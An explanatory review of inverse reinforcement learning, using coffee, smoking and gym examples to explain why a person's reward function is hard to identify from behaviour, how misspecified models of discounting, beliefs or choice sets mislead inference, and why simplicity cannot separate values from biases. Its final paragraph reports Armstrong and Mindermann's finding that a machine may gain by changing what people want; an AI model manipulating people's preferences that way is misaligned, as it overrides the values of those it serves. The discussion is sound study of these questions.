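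In their longer study, Skalse and Abate used this result to work out what a machine can learn under each behavioural model. If people are Boltzmann-rational, or choose as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes, and the machine has the right model, then unlimited data determine the reward function except for changes by shaping and redistribution. The machine learns the person's complete ranking of policies, and the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as it acts in the environment where it learned. If the person always chooses optimally, the machine learns only which policies are best, and only if the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Otherwise, someone who likes tea and coffee equally but always orders tea will look like someone who prefers tea.

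### Why new circumstances matter

Suppose the coffee machine breaks for good. With Ana's own rewards, pressing the button now brings −2 and leaving brings 0.6, so she should leave. The middle column gives the same answer. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping alone never changes the best policy, whatever the transition probabilities. The last column gives the wrong answer because its numbers depend on the old success rate, so pressing the button still brings 1.6. A household robot that had learned those numbers would leave the broken machine out for Ana to press instead of fetching her a cup from the café.

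Economists and many IRL researchers let rewards depend only on the state and the action. Rewards of this kind cannot represent the middle column, where a successful brew and a failed one earn different rewards, so shaping always involves averaging over outcomes. This is why Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions can explain today's behaviour equally well but imply different behaviour under new transition probabilities.

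Shaping causes problems when the discount factor changes. If a robot plans for Ana with γ = 0.5, her own rewards make brewing worth −2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 0, less than the 0.6 for leaving. With the rewards in the middle column, brewing is still worth 1.6 because the reward comes immediately.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can rank policies very differently after even a small change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. They measure this difference on a scale from 0, for the same order, to 1, for the opposite order. It can reach 1 if the transition probabilities differ at all from those under which the machine learned, even in a single state. In almost any environment, it can also reach 1 if the discount factor differs at all.

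In the kitchen example, giving the state with coffee a potential of −200 changes the reward for a successful brew to −182 and the reward for drinking the coffee to 205. At γ = 0.9, brewing is still worth exactly 1.6. At γ = 0.89, it is worth −0.04, so the robot tells Ana to leave, although brewing is still clearly better by her own rewards.

Nobody would believe those numbers about a cup of coffee, and a Bayesian observer whose prior favoured small rewards would give them almost no weight. So the theorem describes the worst case rather than the usual one. But a preference for small or simple rewards would not help the observer reject the last column of the table, which is simpler than the true rewards and has smaller numbers.

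### Watching the same person in several environments

Suppose the observer also sees Ana in a hotel where the machine works only half the time, and she brews there on 41 per cent of mornings. At home, brewing beats leaving by 1, and in the hotel it loses by 0.35. Only the chance of getting a cup has changed, from 0.8 to 0.5, which is a loss of 0.27 of a cup after discounting. That loss lowers the value of brewing relative to leaving by 1.35, so a cup must be worth 5. This rules out the button-pressing theory, because pressing would be just as attractive in the hotel. The middle column still fits. To reject it, the observer has to assume that the reward for brewing doesn't depend on whether the machine works.

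In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that observing a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to determine their reward function up to an added constant. This holds if the person chooses as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes, and if their reward function stays the same and depends only on the state and the action.

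Requiring the environments to be *sufficiently different* rules out some pairs. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the true reward with a different potential in each environment can produce the same wrong reward function in both. Ana's home and hotel fail this test. Subtracting 1 from the rewards for both brewing and leaving doesn't change her behaviour in either place, because every morning starts in the same state and nothing she does leads back to it. The observer can therefore learn that brewing is worse than the walk by 2.6, but not what either is worth.

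Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. They call ambiguity *experimental* if more observation can remove it, and illustrate this with an animal in a maze. The animal always takes the shortest path to a spot x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a spot y and pass through it when that adds no steps. Observing it in a maze with different walls shows that it does like y. In another maze, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which begins to show how much more it likes x than y.

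If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities at will, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function apart from its zero point and scale:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states and let the person choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Do the same for the worst.
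2. **Offer gambles.** In every other state, let the person choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. **Adjust α.** Halve the range of possible values each time until the person is nearly indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst to best.

The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the accuracy required. For a hundred states and an accuracy of one hundredth, this gives about 21 experiments.

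Amin and Singh themselves call this degree of control unrealistic. In a more modest test, the experimenter could only move walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They ran Ng and Russell's margin method on one maze at a time, trying over a thousand combinations of maze and setting, and even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the right one. With people, experimenters cannot stage the most important comparisons, such as a gamble between the best and the worst life someone might lead, and a person who did face that gamble might not choose well. The method also assumes that the person's values stay the same from one environment to the next.

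One environment can be enough to identify a person's reward function if its states connect in the right way. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that maximum entropy IRL can do this only if the graph of possible moves is "coverable and aperiodic". Roughly, the person must be able to get everywhere, and the environment must not impose a fixed rhythm on their visits. If someone has to alternate between home and work, for example, and their rewards depend only on where they are, raising the reward for being at home adds the same amount to every plan, so it never affects a choice. Cao and colleagues generalised this result and Fu and colleagues' proof for adversarial IRL, but only for rewards that don't depend on the action, which excludes people who care how they get what they want.

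### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually have data from a single environment that they cannot change. Those who forecast the effects of changing Denmark's car tax, which had hardly ever varied, must have relied on some assumption that they could not check against the sales data. One common approach is to fix the reward for one action, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action, in every state. This leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, so the economist can solve for all of them.

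The inferred rewards are only as accurate as the anchors. In Ana's kitchen, suppose an economist sets the reward for leaving without coffee to zero. Once Ana has coffee, drinking it is the only action in the model, so its reward has to be the other anchor, and suppose the economist sets that to zero too. The one number in the data, 73 per cent, then implies a reward of 1 for brewing. The model predicts that number perfectly, but it also implies that coffee is worthless and that Ana will keep pressing the button of a broken machine. With anchors of 0.6 for leaving and 5 for drinking, the same calculation gives the correct reward of −2, but an economist who already knew those numbers would have little need for the method. Lee and colleagues had a better reason to set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, because a reader who has stopped gets nothing more from it.

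Some forecasts don't depend on the anchors. Suppose someone offers Ana a bonus worth 0.5 to her each time she brews. The difference in Q rises from 1 to 1.5, so she will brew on 82 per cent of mornings, whichever of the reward functions that fit her behaviour is the true one. Rawat and Rust report that researchers have identified important classes of forecasts that are robust in this way. A machine could therefore sometimes predict correctly how a person will respond to a change without knowing what they value. It would have much less basis for judging whether the change was good for them.

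### People who do not discount exponentially

The analysis so far assumes that people discount the future exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Behavioural scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting fits people's behaviour better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

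Their behaviour then depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership and never uses it. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they won't use it and doesn't buy it. The same reward function thus leads to three kinds of behaviour, each of which could reasonably count as choosing well. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

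Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every environment, behaviour like this leaves the reward function too ambiguous to determine what the person should do under a different form of discounting, unless both forms discount the first step of delay equally. If the gym example is changed so that exercising brings only −1 and the benefits bring nothing, a sophisticated person with these rewards behaves exactly like the sophisticated person above, since buying and exercising each still look worse than going home by 1. A machine that advised both people as if they discounted exponentially, with γ = 0.9, would value joining and exercising at 8.9 for the original person, who needs help to overcome impatience, and at −1.9 for the other, who just dislikes the gym.

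### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even an observer who knows exactly what someone wants may be unable to predict what that person will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems that maximise a known measure of success and are right about the effects of their decisions in the environment where people observed them.

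In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each succeeds. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two accounts of how blood pressure, treatment and illness are connected, both of which match everything the AI has seen or done. Under one account, the first treatment helps 20 per cent of the new patients and the second helps 80 per cent. Under the other, the first helps 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent. The AI will choose according to whichever account it has learned, and no one can tell from its record which one that is.

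Bellot and colleagues also derived the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. This condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the old environment, for instance if many of the earlier patients had that blood pressure. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, so it should apply equally to a person whose beliefs the observer has to guess.

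## What goes wrong when the machine's model of people is wrong?

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a person who walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has already closed. If a machine has the opening hours and wrongly assumes that the person knows them too, it can't explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it infers that the person likes the walk. A machine that acted on this inference would send the person on another walk instead of helping them get a drink.

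Watching more trips like this one would only make the machine more confident in its wrong conclusion, because its behavioural model assumes that everyone knows the opening hours. Researchers call such a mismatch between the assumed model and the way people really choose *misspecification*. It adds to the ambiguity described in the last section, which remains even when the model is right.

### Beliefs, actions and plans

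In MDP terms, the walker is wrong about the transition probabilities, because they think going to the café will probably get them a drink. Other cases are harder to explain. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their values. In another case, a program that monitors someone's keystrokes infers that they like resetting their passwords, when in fact they keep forgetting them.

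A machine's model can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If the model wrongly treats an action as possible, the machine may infer that the person badly wanted to avoid it. With film, the machine first has to work out what the actions are. Suppose a video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's head beforehand, which the video doesn't show. A program that labels the blow as an action like any other assumes without evidence that it reflects those values. This weakens one of Russell's reasons for optimism, the enormous written and filmed record of human behaviour, because most of that record isn't divided into states and actions.

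Online records of what people do have gaps. Companies have many short snapshots of different people but few long histories of one person, so when two users behave differently, it is hard to tell whether they have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. The few long histories leave out whatever happens offline. A log may show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or internship the notes were for.

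Long-term plans can lead a program to infer the wrong values even when it has a complete record of what someone did. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A program that accounts for the plan could be right every day, but if it gets two days wrong because of a small error in the details, it scores worse than the first program, which is completely wrong about the person's values. That mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the first program predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

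The true explanation should also predict how the person goes about the work, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this will be enough to make the machine favour it. They point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences are built like trees, yet programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs based on trees.

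Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed case concerns procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so someone who chose optimally would start on the first day or never. When they ran Bayesian IRL on her choices, a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality, with an unknown β, assigned a very high probability after six days to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally wrote it, the program attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which explained the unused gym membership in the last section. It never assigned a high probability to the paper not being worth the effort.

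### How much error a model can tolerate

No behavioural model will ever be perfect, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inferred values are wrong too. In 2023, Skalse and Abate gave this question an exact form. Let f be the machine's behavioural model, which turns any reward function into a policy, and let g be the process that really produces the person's behaviour. If the person's reward function is R\*, the machine observes the policy g(R\*). Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

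f(R′) = g(R\*)

The machine's model f is *robust* to the error if the inferred reward R′ is equivalent to the true reward R\*, whatever R\* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R\* to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that f leads to an equivalent reward when there is no error, and that f can account for any behaviour the real process g produces.

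| Assumed model | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if there is no error | Practically never, even without error |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes the best action most often in every state | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

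The optimality model tolerates nothing because it treats whatever the person does as best.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates far more error. Even if the exponential formula is quite wrong, the machine will still identify the best action as long as people choose it more often than any other. If several actions tie for best, people must choose them equally often. An error in β does even less harm because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The observer in the first section who assumed β = 0.5 overestimated the value of Ana's coffee but still correctly concluded that brewing was better than leaving.

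In their longer study, Skalse and Abate argue that other models are likely to share this tolerance. If behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, people must become less reliable as the stakes shrink. As all of Ana's rewards approach zero, for example, her behaviour must approach that of a person who cares about nothing. An error about the stakes can therefore offset a model's error about reliability, so that the ranking is still correct.

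The guarantee requires that a person take the best action most often, so it covers occasional slips but not the people Russell was worried about. Alice waits on eight days out of nine, and the smoker in the first section smokes every evening.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for the discount factor, which researchers usually choose somewhat arbitrarily. More realistic psychology will not necessarily help, since they also proved that any model in which behaviour depends on rewards only through Q has the same weakness when the transition probabilities are wrong.

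### Why a wrong discount factor matters

Suppose Ana discounts with γ = 0.9, as before, but the machine assumes γ = 0.5. It is given that β = 1 and that leaving is worth 0.6. From the 73 per cent of mornings when she brews, it correctly infers that brewing is worth 1.6. If it is also given that brewing has an immediate reward of −2, it will infer that coffee is worth 9, because −2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.6. The true value is 5, so a robot that used this estimate might overpay on her behalf, spending 6 on a cup at the café.

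The inference gets worse if the machine doesn't know Ana's reward for brewing. A reward of 4 for brewing and −6 for drinking the coffee fits just as well, since 4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−6) is also 1.6. These rewards describe someone who likes making coffee and dislikes drinking it. Under these rewards and Ana's real discount factor, brewing is worth 4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (−6) = −0.32, so a robot that later learned the right γ would tell her to leave without coffee.

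This could not have happened if the machine had assumed γ = 0.9 from the start. It might still have been wrong about why Ana brews, but every reward function that fitted her behaviour would have made brewing worth 1.6. Shaping and redistribution leave Ana's choices unchanged only under the discount factor and transition probabilities used to calculate them. An ambiguity that was harmless in her kitchen under the correct model therefore becomes harmful under a wrong one.

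### Small errors and the distance between rewards

The 2023 results covered only whether two reward functions were equivalent, not how much they differed. Skalse and Abate wrote then that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to a nearly correct ranking. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed.

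Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking. Changing the reward for tea from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the ranking, even though the numbers are almost the same. They used what they call a STARC metric, which gives the scale in the last section, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, the metric picks the one whose rewards have the smallest sum of squares, then scales it to a length of 1. It does this for both reward functions and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a machine that may be off by 0.5 has learned very little. The metric also gives upper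 and lower bounds on how much a person could lose in the worst case if a machine pursued the wrong one of the two.

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no model of the usual kind can guarantee an error below 0.5. One of their examples, with numbers added here, concerns someone who walks across a grid and wrongly believes that the floor is slippery. They think a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. They dislike going straight right (−1) but like sliding diagonally (2), so they expect an average reward of 1 and keep stepping right. Moving left has the same rewards with the signs reversed. A machine that knows the floor is dry infers that they prefer going straight right to going straight left, when they actually prefer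 the opposite.

The walker's mistake here is large. If they had expected to slide only once in a hundred steps, a slide would have had to be worth 199 to produce the same behaviour. Tiny errors lead to large reversals only when rewards are this extreme, and the theorem includes such cases because it covers every possible reward function.

Another theorem shows that if a model's predicted behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, even a slight difference between actual and predicted behaviour can lead to an error close to 1. The difference can have any cause, including a limited number of observations. If Ben likes tea better than coffee by 0.01 and β = 1, he orders tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If he likes coffee better by 0.01, he orders tea 49.75 per cent of the time, so a very small disturbance can reverse the inferred preference. This hardly matters when Ben is almost indifferent. But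 Skalse and Abate show that excluding reward functions with small values doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel each other out through shaping and leave an equally slight preference.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also found a bad case. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, someone can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still have a reward function very far from the inferred one. But the proof requires changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe, which no ordinary human bias would do.

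Their main theorem sets a limit on the average error:

average reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters of the reward function. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable people's actions are under the model than in reality, averaged over the situations people actually get into. The constant c describes how sharply the model's fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. For c to be positive, behaviour must respond to rewards in an orderly way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

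They worked out what the theorem implies for people who misjudge the transition probabilities. With A actions and rewards no larger than R, the model error is at most

2AR / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is the largest total difference between the true and the imagined probabilities. This limit can be too loose to be useful. In Ana's kitchen, with two actions, rewards up to 5 and γ = 0.9, it is 2,000 × Δ. If she thinks that her coffee machine works 80.5 per cent of the time instead of 80, Δ is 0.01 and the limit is 20. A model with an error of 20 would typically make people's actual choices about 500 million times too improbable.

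The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grid worlds, simulated people who overestimated their control over events, or who cared too little about the future, had to choose between a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping point. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew without sudden jumps as their behaviour moved further from the machine's model. Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine had to infer the position of the pad, and at first it assumed near-perfect piloting. The researchers then improved its model in steps by mixing in more of a policy copied from the players, and the estimate improved at each step.

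This assumes a favourable kind of improvement, in which every step moves the model straight towards the right answer. A psychologist who corrects one bias but overlooks another can't be sure of doing that. Still, the result agrees with an earlier study, cited by Skalse and Abate, in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many biases from the psychological literature. They found that the errors in the inferred rewards could be large, but shrank as the model improved.

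The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and they limit the average error over the data a machine might see. Skalse and Abate allow many reward functions to fit and ask for a guarantee that holds for all of them. Suppose the machine in Ana's kitchen assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9. If the value of coffee is the only thing it doesn't know, it estimates 5.06 instead of 5. If it doesn't know the reward for brewing either, extreme rewards like those in the last section also fit, such as 144 for brewing and −200 for drinking. With the true γ, those rewards make leaving the better choice.

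In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the machine had to find a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Human values involve many unknown numbers, so in this respect they are closer to the situation that Skalse and Abate analyse. However, nobody's values were chosen to make the machine fail, and a machine that could rule out absurd rewards in advance might avoid the worst cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that anyone who narrows down the candidates must keep the true reward function among them.

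### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered, rather than how they weighed them. Suppose a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

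Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes like this in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person took the best route they knew of, and the robot had to infer from that route how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The robot's list of routes the person could have taken differed from the real one. The table shows how much worse the robot did, on average, than it would have with the right list. For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2.

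| Did the person know the best route? | How the robot's list differed from the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some routes missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Some routes added, including the best | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing and some added, including the best | 2.059 |

In all five cases, the median loss was zero, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. When the person knew the best route, the losses and gains roughly balanced. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person knew only two terrible routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other terrible route and included shorter, safer ones that the person had never considered. The chosen route was the longest on the robot's list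 and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with as much lava as possible.

The routes in these tests were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake in a fifth grid. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests, but the robot's model of the person also included routes that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This mistake reduced the reward by 0.666.

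Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options. In their tests, adding options did much less harm than adding some and leaving out others. But this approach can fail, as it does in their peanut example, where the robot assumes too many options and gets the shopper's preferences exactly backwards because the shopper saw only one packet.

### Information missing from the record

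Sometimes people act on information the machine doesn't have. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose the wrong one 25 per cent of the time.

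Benac and colleagues' method assumes instead that the doctors are experts who choose almost optimally, and estimates how much information must be missing for that to be true. It first fits one reward function to all the patients. Then, keeping that function fixed, it looks for the smallest adjustments to each patient's rewards that would make the doctors' decisions look right. In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers hid the information themselves, the adjustments had an average size of 1.2 or 1.1 when they hid one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they hid two.

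They also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, whom doctors could treat with drugs, fluids, both or neither. Using all 14 recorded clinical measurements and the time, standard IRL matched 63 per cent of the doctors' decisions. The adjustments raised this to 89 per cent and averaged 5.6 in size. When the program was given only the time, it needed adjustments of 13.7 to reach 90 per cent. Adding measurements that hardly predicted the doctors' decisions left the size almost unchanged, at 13.6, which suggests that the method responds to the relevance of the data rather than the amount.

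The high match is less impressive than it looks, because the program fitted each patient's adjustments to the same decisions that the adjustments were then used to explain. The size of the adjustments also reflects anything else that makes doctors differ from the fitted policy, such as habit, haste or error. If a quarter of the doctors were choosing the wrong treatment, the method would count their errors as missing information.

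## Can a machine learn people's mistakes and their values together?

Carl lights a cigarette 90 per cent of the times he could. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, his choices reveal only the total pull of smoking over not smoking, which is ln 9, or about 2.2. That may all be liking. Or he may dislike smoking by 0.8 but feel a momentary temptation of 3 whenever he has a packet in his pocket, which also adds up to 2.2. Observing him for another year would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is liking.

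A machine that makes wrong assumptions about people's mistakes infers the wrong values. An obvious remedy is to infer the mistakes along with the values, but Carl's case shows why this is hard. Both accounts predict his behaviour equally well, but a helpful robot would buy him cigarettes under one and keep them out of the house under the other.

Seeing Ana in a hotel helped to show what coffee is worth to her, but a similar change of circumstances may not show whether Carl likes smoking. Suppose he has to decide each morning, with no cigarettes nearby, whether he will smoke that evening. If the temptation works only at close range, he will choose to smoke on 31 per cent of mornings. If he truly likes smoking, he will choose it on 90 per cent. Suppose the figure is 31 per cent. One observer might conclude that Carl is weak in the evenings, and another that he enjoys smoking but guilt pulls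 him 3 the other way in the mornings. Both accounts fit both sets of choices, so an observer can infer that the choices differ by 3 but not which of them is the mistake.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem arises for every possible behaviour. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all their errors and biases. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the machine has complete information about the environment and about what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

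Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and it can rule out only the planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

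This is much worse than the ambiguity in Ana's kitchen, where all the reward functions that fitted her behaviour agreed that brewing was worth 1 more than leaving. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large the resulting loss could be. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Carl and abstaining −1, or the other way round. A robot that makes the wrong choice for him loses 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in either case, and it can't guarantee a smaller average loss.

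### Why simplicity does not help

In every science, unlimited explanations fit the data, and scientists usually choose among them with Occam's razor, a preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their main result is that some absurd accounts of a person are among the shortest, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. The table applies three of these accounts, which they call degenerate pairs, to someone who smokes every evening.

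| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed behaviour from any reward function | 0 for everything | He cares about nothing and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

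The argument has two steps. Write K for the length of the shortest program, and c for the length of a few extra instructions. A program that produces a compatible planner and reward function will also produce the policy if we add the instruction to run one on the other:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each degenerate pair needs only a few instructions beyond the policy:

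K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

The greedy pair, for instance, needs a rule that returns 1 if an action is the one π takes and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds the largest number. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest possible account.

The true pair of planner and reward function is probably longer, because it has to include facts that the policy leaves out. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but the pair must also determine what they would have paid without the bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who chose between gambles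 disagreed about which choices were rational, sometimes changing their minds when someone argued with them.

Even if the true pair were as short as the degenerate ones, it would have a rival of almost exactly its own length. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p does with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Describing this sign-reversed pair takes only two more minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. In Carl's case, the reversal turns someone who likes smoking by 2.2 and tends to choose what he likes into someone who dislikes smoking by 2.2 and tends to choose what he dislikes.

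### What the complexity argument assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the true pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as changing a sign or running a planner on a reward function, have short programs. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, but it is hard to imagine one in which changing a sign requires a long program.

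A more serious gap is that they argue that the true pair is longer but don't prove it, and they label the claim a conjecture. But even if the conjecture is wrong, the true pair only ties with the degenerate ones, and the sign-reversed pair remains. Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the indifferent pair any less simple, because its planner never has to evaluate a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But someone could get around that requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

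The result allows simple explanations of behaviour to contain values. A program that plays chess by searching for a win is far shorter than a list of the right move in every position, so a search for the shortest program might well find one with a goal in it. But the same program also gives a short indifferent pair, whose planner searches for a win whatever reward function it receives. The goal is still in this pair, but it is wrongly labelled as part of the planner. So simplicity may help a machine find the structure behind a person's behaviour, and the theorem concerns which part of that structure to call the person's values.

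Examining how a person reaches a decision might settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, which loses only if her opponent holds the other two tens. He bets as if he has them, and she calls. She may want his money and call because he is unlikely to have two tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has them. Her reward functions in the two stories are exact opposites, and she chooses well in both. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from his manner and calls when it is low. We would still have to make sure that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was one, and in a brain we would have to find that quantity without any labels.

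Practical methods restrict the possible planners in advance, so they don't need a guarantee that covers every conceivable one. Sometimes the restriction is so tight that it almost eliminates the problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) considers players in a competitive game who are Boltzmann-rational to an unknown degree. Their choices depend on the product of consistency and reward. The same is true of Carl, so if we didn't know his β, we couldn't distinguish him from someone twice as consistent whose liking was half as strong. If we assume an overall size for the rewards, we can recover both the rewards and the players' consistency, provided that the players don't simply choose at random and that their choices carry enough information to separate the features of the reward. If we assume the wrong size, we still recover the relative importance of the features correctly. But this works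 because the model excludes temptation, which was Carl's problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumption that fills the gap a *normative assumption*. It is about which reward functions are likely, or what counts as choosing reasonably well, and no observation of behaviour could supply it. They compare the gap to the one between "is" and "ought" in moral philosophy. They think a few normative assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest. People must share some of these assumptions, because they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

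The computer scientist Rohin Shah made a similar point in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast. Shah said that every inference relies on some notion of what is simple or reasonable, even the inference that the sun will not switch off tomorrow. The comparison only partly holds, because someone who is wrong about the sun will find out tomorrow, while a machine with the wrong assumption about Carl may keep predicting his smoking correctly for the rest of his life.

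The choice of assumption also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose Carl smokes more after a company shows him manipulative advertisements. His behavior is compatible with the advertisements overriding his values, but also with his choosing well in pursuit of new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may gain by changing what people want even if it assigns a very low probability to the new wants being genuine. It can pick wants that are so easy to satisfy that the large reward if they are genuine may make up for that low probability.

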